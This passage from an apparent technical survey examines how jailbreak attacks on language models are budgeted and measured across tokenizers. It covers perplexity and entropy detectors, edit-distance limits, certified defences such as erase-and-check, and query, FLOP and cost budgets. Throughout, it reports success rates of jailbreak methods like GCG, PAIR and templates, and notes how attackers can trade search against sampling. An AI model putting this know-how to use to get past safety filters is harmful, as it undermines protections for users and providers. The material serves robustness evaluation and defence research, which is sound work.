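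*Broken-Token*, which cites the N-gram filter as earlier work, filters prompts by the number of characters per token. Its best threshold ranged from 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokenizer to 2.92 for GPT-4o's. With these thresholds, it distinguished ordinary English prompts from disguised ones at least 99.7 percent of the time. Short tokens probably help Chinese requests pass the bigram filter, but they make those requests look like disguised text under *Broken-Token*'s filter, so the method needs a second tokenizer to recognize such scripts.

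*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) goes back to using a language model for detection. The detector measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at each point in the user's message. It uses the uncertainty on the system prompt as a baseline, adds up the excess and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. In tests on 1,012 attacks and as many harmless prompts, it beat the best windowed perplexity filter on all six chat models. About 80 percent of its alarms came inside the adversarial suffix, compared with 17 to 46 percent for windowed perplexity.

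This may well be a better detector, but it would make a poor shared budget if each target computed its own uncertainty.

An N-gram filter that counted bytes would need no reference tokenizer. It would have to count bytes from the start, because converting the existing score to bits per byte wouldn't remove the tokenizer's influence. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that even untrained models get different scores in bits per byte if their tokenizers differ. Such a model gives every token a probability of 1/*V*, so its score is log₂(*V*) times the number of tokens per byte. For Berlin's sentence about the fox, the score is 4.49 bits per byte with Llama 2's tokenizer, 4.24 with Llama 3's and 4.70 with GPT-4o's.

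The bigram model behaves like an untrained one wherever it lacks data. After a token that never occurs in the corpus, add-one smoothing gives each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/32,000. Dividing by the number of bytes does not remove this dependence on vocabulary size.

A filter that counts bytes would need sequences of about seven bytes, the length of two Llama 2 tokens in English, because much shorter ones would miss most odd combinations of words. But there are 7 × 10^16 possible seven-byte sequences, compared with about a billion possible pairs of Llama 2 tokens. Even a very large corpus would leave out many harmless sequences, and add-one smoothing would handle them badly. The filter would therefore need a method that falls back on shorter sequences when a longer one is not in the corpus.

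Counting words would suit English better, but every misspelling would count as a new word, and Chinese has no spaces to mark where words end. Neither unit would solve the problem with Finnish, which is rare in Dolma however one counts it, so solving it would take a corpus with more Finnish.

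## Limits on edit distance

Perplexity and N-gram filters measure how unusual a text is, without comparing it to the text the attacker started from. An edit-distance limit instead caps the number of changes from that starting text, however unusual the result.

The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions between two sequences. A program computes it on longer and longer beginnings of the two sequences. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* units of one and the first *j* units of the other, with *d*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *d*(0, *j*) = *j*. If the last units of the two beginnings match, *d*(*i*, *j*) equals *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1). Otherwise

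*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 + min( *d*(*i* − 1, *j*), *d*(*i*, *j* − 1), *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) )

where the three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. The simpler Hamming distance counts only substitutions. It compares two sequences position by position, so it exists only when they have the same length.

### The same change in characters and tokens

Both distances need a unit. The table compares *hats* and *hath* in characters and in the tokens of the two invented toy tokenizers.

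| Unit | *hats* | *hath* | Hamming | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | h · a · t · s | h · a · t · h | 1 | 1 |
| Tokenizer A | hat · s | h · a · th | undefined | 3 |
| Tokenizer B | hat · s | hat · h | 1 | 1 |

Changing the last letter is one character edit. It is also one token edit with Tokenizer B, but three with Tokenizer A, because the new *h* merges with the *t* before it and breaks up *hat*. A limit of two token edits would therefore allow this change against a model that uses Tokenizer B but not against one that uses Tokenizer A.

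The same effect occurs with numbers in real tokenizers. Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which groups digits in threes from the left, splits 123456789 into *123 · 456 · 789*. Adding a 5 in front gives *512 · 345 · 678 · 9*, which shares no token with the original and is four token edits away. Longer numbers need more edits, with no upper limit. Qwen 3 gives each digit its own token, so the same insertion is always one edit.

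A single token edit can also change many characters. GPT-2's tokenizer has *the* and *thanks* as single tokens, and swapping one for the other takes four character edits. A limit of *k* token edits caps the character edits at *k* times the length of the longest token in the vocabulary, but that cap is very loose and differs between tokenizers.

The number of texts within one edit differs even more. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, a sequence of *n* units from an alphabet of size *V* has at most (*V* + 1)(2*n* + 1) sequences within one edit. For Berlin's sentence about the fox, this limit is 11,616 with the 95 printable characters of plain English text, about 1.2 million with Llama 2's tokens and about 4 million with Llama 3's.

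### Why researchers count different units

Studies of typos measure edit distance in characters because readers usually understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* introduces Charmer, an attack that searches for the fewest character edits that make a classifier give the wrong label. The paper argues for counting characters partly because attacks on tokens often change a sentence's meaning. Hou and colleagues, who developed one such attack, reported in 2023 that 56.5 percent of their altered sentences had a different meaning.

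Many earlier attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms, so researchers count the changed words, often as a percentage of the text. A percentage limit suits datasets whose texts vary in length. A 10% limit allows about four changed words in an average item from AG-News, a dataset of short news stories, and about 38 in an average article from SatNews, a dataset used for detecting unreliable news.

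Suffix searches such as GCG measure edits in tokens. They usually leave the request unchanged, so the token distance from the original equals the length of the suffix, apart from any merges where the request and suffix meet. An attacker who can input tokens directly can also change the tokens without changing any characters.

### Certificates from random deletion

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within the limit can work. For a classifier *f*, a text *x* and a limit of *k* edits, it guarantees that

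*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *k*

The certified radius is the largest such *k* that the method can prove. A text without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the method may be too weak to prove it robust.

Checking every altered text is infeasible beyond one or two edits. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by deleting most of the input at random. The paper tests the method on MalConv, a program that labels files malicious or harmless from their raw bytes. For each file, the method deletes every byte independently with probability *p*, runs the classifier on what is left, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the majority label.

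The proof compares the original with an altered version and applies the same random deletions to everything the two have in common. If they differ by *k* edits, the chance that all the edited bytes disappear is *p*^*k*. When that happens, the two remainders are identical and get the same label. So if a share *μ* of the remainders voted for the winning label originally, at least

*μ* − 1 + *p*^*k*

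of them vote for it after the attack. With two possible labels, the majority can't change while this is above one half. Huang and colleagues organize the full proof around the longest subsequence that the two inputs share, and it covers insertions and substitutions even though the system itself only deletes.

At a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 138 bytes and a 90 percent vote gives 101. The median radius in the tests was 137 bytes. The smoothed classifier sees only about one byte in 200, yet its accuracy on unaltered files was 96.5 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for the ordinary classifier. Huang and colleagues report that 91 percent of files were both correctly classified and certified against 128 byte edits. The system can't compute *μ* exactly and estimates it from samples, so each certificate holds only with high probability.

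### From bytes to words

The proof treats the classifier as a black box, so it holds whether or not the classifier contains a tokenizer. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit when it extends the method to text. It defines edit distance with an "adversary's tokenizer", which is separate from the model's tokenizer and only determines what counts as one edit. The adversary's tokenizer could split text into characters, but in the experiments it splits at spaces, to match earlier work on word-level attacks. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a language model that Huang and colleagues trained as a classifier.

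| Task | Average length in words | Median certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 37.8 | 2 |
| IMDB (opinions of films) | 231.2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228.2 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 269.9 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 384.8 | 8 |

The deletion rate for SpamAssassin and LUN was 90 percent. At that rate, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six words, so the medians are the highest the method can produce.

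A robustness certificate measured in word edits can be converted to character edits, because one character edit causes at most two word edits. For example, inserting a space can turn *rather* into *rat her*. A certified radius of six word edits therefore covers any three character edits, or any six that don't add or remove spaces. There is no such bound for Llama 3.1's tokens, because inserting one digit can change arbitrarily many of them.

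Deleting more words raises the limit, but short texts have few words to lose. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate with the length of the text. On LUN, its most elaborate version increased the mean radius from 4.9 to 10.7 words, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 98.2 to 95.1 percent. On Yelp reviews, where the classifier chooses among five ratings, the best mean radius in the paper's main comparison was just under one word.

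Both text papers also compare methods by the number of texts inside the certified radius, which depends on vocabulary size. *CERT-ED* assumes 50,265 possible words because that is the size of RoBERTa's token vocabulary, though Huang and colleagues note that the number is properly part of the threat model. With Gemma 2's vocabulary size of 256,128, a radius of six substitutions would contain about 17,500 times as many texts, although the guarantee would be the same.

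Other certificates cover fewer kinds of edit. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for large language models, uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of modified tokens. Its guarantee doesn't cover a text with one extra word, because that text has a different length.

### A certificate for character edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, prove a guarantee for characters without any random sampling. Their classifier scores each possible label, and the margin *g* is the gap between the winning score and another label's. If one character edit can change this gap by at most *G*, the other label can't win within

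⌊*g* / *G*⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The smallest such value over all the other labels is the certified radius.

Finding *G*, the Lipschitz constant, is the hard part. The first layer turns characters into vectors, and Levenshtein distance isn't defined for continuous vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use an extension that measures each replacement by the distance between the two vectors. They bound how much each layer can stretch this distance and multiply the bounds to get *G*. During training they also divide each layer's output by that layer's bound, which keeps *G* at or below 1.

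On AG-News, the classifier got 74.8 percent of texts right with no edits. The certification method guaranteed that 38.8 percent would be classified correctly under any single character edit, and 13.9 percent under any two. For single edits, the researchers could also test every possibility, up to 85,686 altered texts per item, and found that 62.1 percent of texts were always classified correctly. The certificate therefore missed more than a third of these texts, but it needed only one run of the model per text and was thousands of times faster than the exhaustive check.

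These classifiers are small convolutional networks that read one character at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list tokenizers among the main obstacles to certifying modern language models this way, and say that doing so would first require computing the tokenizer's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause. If it were *L*, a certificate for *k* token edits would cover *k*/*L* character edits.

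The example above shows that no finite *L* works for numbers of every length when a tokenizer groups digits in threes. A bound for a particular text may still be possible, because most tokenizers split at spaces, which keeps a change within a word or two, but the bound would depend on the tokenizer. A radius of two token edits covers the change from *hats* to *hath* with Tokenizer B, but the same change requires a radius of three with Tokenizer A.

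### Certificates against added tokens

The certificates so far protect a classifier's label. For jailbreaks, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that checks whether a prompt is harmful before the chat model sees it. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt and then on each version made by removing the last one, two, and up to *d* tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

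If the attacker appended at most *d* tokens to a harmful request *P*, one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*. So if the filter recognizes *P* alone as harmful, the procedure also rejects *P* with any suffix of up to *d* tokens.

The certified rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92 percent on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100 percent on 120 requests with a smaller model trained for the task. Unlike the other certified rates, it doesn't fall as the limit grows. Raising *d* makes the procedure slower, however, and gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. At *d* = 20, the procedure still accepted about 97 percent of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with the smaller model.

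Checking a prompt takes much more computation if the attacker may put tokens anywhere. There are 768,211 ways to remove up to six tokens from a 30-token prompt, whereas guarding against a 20-token suffix requires checking only 20 shortened versions. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, even with the smaller filter.

Erase-and-check covers only insertions. If the attacker also rewords the request, no amount of erasing recovers the original, and the guarantee no longer applies.

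The proof also has a gap when attackers type text. It assumes that attaching the suffix leaves the original request's tokens unchanged, but merges at the border can change them. In the earlier example of *rat* followed by *hat*, Tokenizer A produces *r · a · th · at*, so erasing from the end gives *rath*, *ra* and *r*, but never *rat*. With Tokenizer B, the first erasure recovers *rat*. The proof doesn't guarantee that a filter will recognize a harmful request with a letter too many or too few, though a real filter probably would.

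Erasing characters instead of tokens would close this gap and make the guarantee independent of the tokenizer. It would take more checks, 80 instead of 20 for an 80-character suffix.

### What 20 certified tokens cover in characters

Suppose two services use erase-and-check with *d* = 20, one counting Llama 2 tokens and the other Llama 3 tokens. Both tokenizers use at most one token per byte, so if we ignore token merges across the boundary between prompt and suffix, both guarantees cover every suffix of up to 20 bytes. That is enough for 20 English letters, but only six Devanagari characters or five four-byte emoji.

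Whether a guarantee covers a suffix longer than 20 bytes depends on the text. At the rates for the fox sentence, 20 tokens hold about 67 characters with Llama 2's tokenizer and 80 with Llama 3's, so only the Llama 3 guarantee would cover a 75-character suffix of similar English. By contrast, the first set of suffixes from Nurlanov and colleagues takes more tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer. If both services raised the limit to 21 tokens, only the Llama 2 guarantee would cover a suffix of average length from that set.

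The token count depends only on the tokenizer that erase-and-check uses. If a tester put the same filter and tokenizer in front of every chat model, the models would have a shared-reference budget, and the certificate would cover the same texts for all of them.

### A cheaper guarantee from 2026

Random-deletion certificates need thousands of model runs per input, which makes them hard to use with large models. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace this test with one that needs little computation, such as checking whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of ordinary inputs, using the original certificate's mathematics to allow for the worst change within the edit-distance limit.

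On ImageNet photographs, the original method certified 70 percent of images with 2,000 model runs each. The faster test certified 56 percent with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues present their method as suitable for language models too, and their definitions allow for limits on token insertions and deletions. A defender who receives a text with up to *k* added tokens has to consider every text that deleting *k* tokens could produce. Erase-and-check relies on the same reasoning.

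The guarantee is weaker, though, because it only limits the average rate at which the test approves inputs whose labels the attacker has changed, which is 5 percent in this experiment. The limit doesn't apply to any particular input or group of inputs. If 3 percent of a service's inputs were in Finnish, the test could be wrong about all of them and still meet the limit. A certified rate of this kind therefore isn't directly comparable with one from *RS-Del* or *CERT-ED*, even at the same edit distance.

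### Edits and meaning

The main objection to edit distance is that it doesn't measure change in meaning. Editing a few characters can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a long paraphrase can preserve it. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues point out that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat". If a sentiment classifier is certified against one-word edits to "He likes cat", it must give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label must be wrong.

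The results in *CERT-ED* fit this objection. The median radius is two words for the IMDB reviews and six for the SpamAssassin emails, although the texts are about equally long. An opinion can depend on a single adjective, whereas signs of spam are usually spread over the whole message. The two classifiers also differ in accuracy, which may contribute to the gap.

One option is to allow only replacements from a fixed list of synonyms. This excludes non-synonyms such as *hates*, but also typos and extra words, and it makes the budget depend on which synonyms the list's writer chose.

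A more flexible reply is to limit semantic distance. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, processes both the original and the altered text. If the results are *u* and *v*, the distance is

1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines Hamming and Levenshtein distance on tokens and adds this measure for paraphrases, with limits between 0.05 and 0.2. It also warns that which texts count as close depends on the embedding model, especially in specialized fields.

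A semantic limit and a character limit can favor quite different attacks. The table gives averages from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* for attacks on an AG-News classifier. The similarity scores come from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Attack | What it changes | Character edits | Similarity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | words | 15.1 | 0.97 | 17.1% |
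| TextFooler | words | 53.2 | 0.84 | 79.0% |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 11.8 | 0.78 | 60.5% |
| Charmer | characters | 3.7 | 0.95 | 98.5% |

A limit of 12 character edits would allow the average text from DeepWordBug and Charmer but reject that from the other two attacks. A minimum similarity of 0.9 would instead allow the average text from BAE-R and Charmer. DeepWordBug's similarity score is probably low more because the encoder handles misspelled words poorly than because the meaning changes for a human reader.

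A shared encoder and threshold set the same formal limit for every target model, as a shared perplexity filter does. But the encoder has its own training data and tokenizer, so it may give a typo or a Hindi paraphrase a lower similarity score than an English synonym. Using each target's own embeddings would have the same problem as self-perplexity, because the allowed texts would again depend on the model under attack.

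People can judge meaning more directly, but they're too slow to take part in a search. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, one attack sent an average of 8,891 queries for each AG-News story. Human checks are therefore practical only for successful attacks. They can correct the attack success rate, but they can't guide the search toward texts that would pass. The results also depend on which languages the readers know and how much change their instructions allow.

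For jailbreaks, closeness to the original request matters less because, as Kumar and colleagues note, a user who wants a harmful answer has no need to hide the changes. The model's reply must still serve the original request, but the judge already checks this. Even with no limit on edits, the judge tends to reject replies to paraphrases that drift too far from the request.

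## Limits on queries and computation

Some researchers limit the attacker's effort instead of the text, because closeness to the original request matters little for jailbreaks. *AdversariaLLM* defends this choice by arguing that realistic attackers can write almost anything. For each attack, the toolkit records the number of queries, elapsed time and FLOPs. Effort can also be measured in money, since hosted services charge for use.

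Such budgets allow the same texts against every model, but the tokenizer can change how many attempts they pay for.

### Calls to the target

The simplest measure of effort is the number of target calls, or replies the attacker gets from the target model. Each independently generated reply counts as one call, even if it is a refusal or the provider blocks it. The Fair-ASR protocol by He and colleagues is based on target calls. Every attack on a hosted model has to make them, and outsiders can count them. Providers also ration access and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests.

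He et al. tested 11 attacks on two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of five of the attacks on JailbreakBench, averaged over the five models.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
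| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Best-of-N keeps trying random changes to the request, while the other four use a second language model to write prompts. Best-of-N starts well behind TAP, matches it at 30 calls and is ahead at 100. Among the eight attacks that can keep producing new prompts, PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Reporting only one of these budgets could therefore lead to quite different conclusions about which attack is strongest, depending on the budget chosen. When He and colleagues resampled the requests for two of the models, the curves kept their general shape, but the error ranges of some attacks overlapped, so small gaps in the table mean little.

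A limit on calls can be applied without a tokenizer, but it doesn't restrict what each call contains. One call can contain a ten-word question or a prompt that fills the model's context window, so an attacker with few calls can put more into each. He et al. acknowledge that counting calls doesn't measure token use, price or the human work of writing templates. For example, one set of eight hand-written templates reached an average ASR of 91.2 percent with at most eight calls per request, but that count excludes the work of writing the templates.

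He and colleagues also use token limits in their protocol, capping most models' replies at 1,024 tokens and those of reasoning models at 3,072. The judge reads at most the first 1,024 tokens of the visible reply. A tester could avoid token limits by capping the number of calls and limiting the length of prompts and replies in characters or bytes.

The attacker may also run their own models, and Fair-ASR counts calls to those separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM reached an ASR of 60 percent with one target call per request, but averaged 17.5 calls to the attacker's model. PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 calls to the attacker's model. ReNeLLM is the better choice for an attacker who fears losing an account, while PAIR may suit one short of computing power.

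Papers count queries differently. *AdversariaLLM* counts forward passes, each of which is one run of the model over its input. Ehghaghi and colleagues allow ten queries per request, but count each step of the suffix search GCG as one query even though it runs 128 candidates through the model. Ten of their queries can therefore involve about 1,300 runs. If a tester also counted every forward pass needed to generate a reply, the total would depend on the tokenizer, because models normally generate one token per pass.

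### Estimating FLOPs

FLOPs put short template attacks and long searches on one scale. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, its parameters. For each token, it multiplies nearly every parameter by an intermediate value and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with *N* parameters needs about

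*C* ≈ 2*NL*

A forward pass through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* FLOPs to process *L* tokens. Some attacks also use a backward pass, which calculates how changes to the input would affect the output and takes about twice as many FLOPs, or 4*NL*.

The tokenizer enters through *L*. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and its tokenizer splits a text into 100 tokens. One forward pass over the text costs

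2 × (8 × 10^9) × 100 = 1.6 × 10^12 FLOPs

If another model of the same size splits the text into 80 tokens, one pass takes 1.28 × 10^12 FLOPs. A budget of 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs allows 1,000 passes over the text with the first model and 1,250 with the second.

FLOPs are a sensible unit for estimating how much compute an attack takes, because the attacker has to process every token. They are a poor unit for judging how well safety training works, because they also depend on the tokenizer. If a developer switched from a tokenizer that encodes an attack in 80 tokens to one that encodes it in 100, the same attack would take 25 percent more compute, even if the model refused exactly the same requests. If ordinary prompts grew by the same proportion, the compute needed to serve honest users would also rise by 25 percent.

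The estimate leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues put this at 2 × layers × context length × width for each token, where width is the number of values the model keeps per token. At a width of 4,096, this term would equal 2*N* only at a context length of about 49,000 tokens, so it hardly matters for short prompts. For very long prompts, it adds to the extra computation a less efficient tokenizer requires, because there are more tokens and each is compared with more earlier ones.

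A FLOP count also excludes work done before the test. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs.

### Dividing by model size

An equal FLOP budget allows many more attempts against a small model than against a large one. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, therefore divide FLOPs by the target's parameter count when they compare models. For a forward pass this gives

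*C* / *N* ≈ 2*L*

which is just twice the number of tokens. A backward pass gives 4*L*. Two models with the same normalized budget may process the same number of tokens, each counted with its own tokenizer.

The study includes a version of Llama 2 and two models from the Llama 3 family. For Berlin's sentence about the fox, the same normalized budget would allow 20 percent more passes against the Llama 3 models than against Llama 2.

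Normalizing is harder when the attack uses a second model. Beyer and colleagues run PAIR with Vicuna-13B as the attacker. If the total includes Vicuna's computation, each token it processes counts as about 1.7 target tokens when the target is Llama 3.1 8B, but as nearly 19 when the target is Gemma 3 1B. Writing the same prompt then uses far more of the budget against the smaller model.

A model's parameter count depends on whether researchers include its two vocabulary tables: an input table, where it looks up each token, and an output table, which it uses to score every possible next token. The lookup takes almost no computation, but the scoring takes 2 × width × *V* FLOPs for each token the model writes, where *V* is the vocabulary size. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes this term and warns that ignoring it can bias estimates for small models. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal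 Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the two tables hold 15 to 67 percent of all parameters, with a vocabulary of only 50,277 tokens.

Beyer and colleagues estimate FLOPs from parameter counts that exclude the input embedding table. Their estimate is roughly right for Llama 3.1 8B but about 30 percent too low for text that Gemma 3 1B writes. Llama has a separate output table of about 525 million parameters, which stays in its count of 7.50 billion. Gemma uses one table of 302 million parameters for both input and output, so its count of 698 million leaves out the output step. Scoring all 262,144 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary takes about 0.6 billion FLOPs per written token, on top of the 1.4 billion in the estimate.

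A tester could instead divide the compute budget by the compute needed to run a fixed reference text through the target. In the example with 100 and 80 tokens, an attacker would get enough compute to run the text 1,000 times through either model. This would correct for both model size and the tokenizer's average efficiency, but as with any conversion between tokenizers, the result would depend on the reference text.

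### Computation needed for a 50 percent success rate

The main study to compare robustness by computation is *Risk Under Pressure*, in which Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models from three families. They attacked the models with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which wraps the request in randomly chosen templates. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and they repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. They measured sequence lengths with the models' actual tokenizers.

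They present the results as risk-compute curves, which plot the share of attacks that have succeeded by each step limit against the average FLOPs spent per request up to that point. They also report the computation at which the attack success rate (ASR) first reaches 50 percent, and list it as infinite if the ASR never gets that high.

The table shows this value in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations, for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on HarmBench requests.

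| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

All three models belong to one family and use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the differences between them. The largest model resists GCG better than the smallest, with an attack success rate after ten steps of 73 percent compared with 99 percent. GCG also requires 20 times as much computation on the largest model, but most of that increase reflects the model's size rather than its resistance. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation, and the extra searching accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.3.

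Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives little protection against templates, which need only 2.8 times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest. That ratio is probably low partly because the computation includes the judge. Even ten replies of 320 tokens from the smallest model would take only 3.2 of its 8.2 TFLOPs, so most of the total must come from the judge, the only other model involved. The judge has eight billion parameters and uses about the same amount of computation whatever the target, which lowers the ratio between large and small targets. An attacker who read the replies personally wouldn't need it. This objection doesn't affect their main evidence, which is that the templates' ASR after ten steps fell only from 99 to 94 percent.

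The published figures also don't quite fit the paper's formula for computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would require 29 to 35 TFLOPs for a single verdict. That exceeds the total for several entries in the table. The totals must therefore count the judge's computation in some other way, and readers would need to know how before comparing them with another study's totals.

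Comparisons between training stages avoid most of these problems, since model size, tokenizer and judge all stay the same. Tulu 3 is an open model built from Llama 3.1 8B and released at several stages of training. Templates took 52.4 TFLOPs to reach a 50 percent ASR against the version trained on example conversations. The figure fell to 40.9 after further training on human preferences and to 25.7 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, so the later stages apparently made the model easier to attack.

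Additional safety training had mixed effects on Qwen 3 4B. It raised the computation needed for PAIR from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs. GCG never reached 50 percent success against the ordinary version, but it reached that rate against the safety-trained version with 189.0 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered prompts in natural language but not the odd strings that GCG finds.

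When models come from different families, their tokenizers may also contribute to differences in attack compute. Under GCG, the final Tulu 3 model needed 503.6 TFLOPs, 26 percent more than the 399.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Tulu 3 is slightly larger, and the two models split the same requests into tokens differently. The totals don't separate the effects of size and tokenization from the effect of better refusals.

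### Searching a larger vocabulary

Vocabulary size can also affect how many attempts a search needs. In a 20-token suffix, an attacker can replace any one of the 20 tokens with any other token in the vocabulary, which gives

20 × (*V* − 1)

possible single-token changes. That is about 640,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 and 5.1 million for one of 256,000. A search that tries 10,000 of them covers 1.6 percent of the possibilities in the first case and 0.2 percent in the second. For changes to two tokens at once, the larger vocabulary offers 64 times as many possibilities.

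A fixed query budget covers a smaller share of a larger vocabulary, but a random search takes longer only if useful changes are also rarer. If one change in 1,000 helps the attack, the search needs about 1,000 trials to find one, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Useful changes could become rarer if most of the extra tokens were useless to the attacker, but the extra tokens might equally include some very effective ones. Practical searches don't try changes at random, so their length can't be predicted just by counting the possible changes.

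There is little evidence from real attacks. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that its attack's optimization problem is harder on Gemma 3 than on Llama 3 because Gemma 3 has a larger vocabulary (262,000 tokens versus 128,000). The study couldn't separate this effect from the effect of differences in the two models' safety training.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a firmer result for robustness certificates. It analyzes a method that replaces each token with a random one with probability *β* and averages the results over many such copies. If *β* and the average result on the original text stay the same, and *β* isn't extremely close to 1, a larger vocabulary never gives a stronger guarantee for the same number of changed tokens and can give a weaker one.

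The proof relies on how much the randomized copies of two texts overlap. The chance that the method turns an original token into the one the attacker chose is *β*/(*V* − 1), which shrinks as the vocabulary grows. With less overlap, the result on the original text constrains the result on the altered one less. This limits what the method can prove, but it doesn't show that models with large vocabularies are easier to attack.

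A limit on trials may favor models with large vocabularies when the attack swaps tokens, but have no such effect when the attacker writes ordinary text. The number of possible 100-character prompts is the same for every model, and a program such as PAIR writes its prompts with its own tokenizer rather than the target's.

### Searching for prompts and sampling replies

An attacker can also use a budget to sample more replies to the same prompt. Chat models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. *AdversariaLLM* records the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies, because the split between the two varies so much across attacks. In a standard GCG attack, the single reply at the end uses less than 0.01 percent of the computation.

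Beyer and colleagues model an attacker who chooses how many search steps to take and how many replies to sample after each, while keeping total computation within a limit *B*. On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOPs and a 256-token reply takes 3.8 × 10^12, so one step uses as much computation as nearly 90 replies. Shifting computation from searching to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same total.

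The best way to divide a budget between new prompts and repeated replies to the same prompt depends on how the budget is measured. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that an attacker should use a new prompt each time if every reply counts equally, but may do better to request several replies per prompt if the budget is measured in FLOPs, because the model then has to read each prompt only once.

The number of replies can change which model looks safer. With one reply per request, GCG succeeded on 25 percent of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 32 percent against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, the rates were 73 and 65 percent. These gaps are small for a test with 100 requests, but a related attack's success rate also rose more against Gemma. Between one reply and 50, it went from 37 to 84 percent against Gemma and from 37 to 68 percent against Llama.

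More replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Human reviewers checked 400 replies that the judge had rated harmful and agreed with only 54 to 59 percent of those ratings. After Beyer and colleagues corrected for this, GCG's success rates with 50 replies were still 70 percent against Gemma and 62 percent against Llama.

### Time and money

Elapsed time is easy to record, but it is hard to compare because, according to Ehghaghi and colleagues, the choice of hardware, software and batch size can change it by orders of magnitude. On a single Nvidia L40S chip, one pass through HarmBench's 200 requests took them between half an hour and an hour with PAIR or templates, and three to ten hours with GCG. Time also isn't always proportional to FLOPs. Beyer and colleagues note that sampling saves as much time as computation only if the attacker generates many replies at once, because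 generating tokens one after another leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. A tokenizer that splits replies into more tokens adds sequential steps.

Money is the most practical measure of an attack budget for hosted models, and providers usually charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attack that makes 1,000 calls, each with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply, costs $24.

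Anthropic said at the release of Claude Opus 4.7 that the model's new tokenizer splits the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Its price list gives the same upper figure for Opus 4.7 and later models. If the price per token stayed the same, a 35 percent increase in tokens would mean that $24 buys about 740 calls instead of 1,000. The model would therefore look more expensive to attack even if it refused the same prompts.

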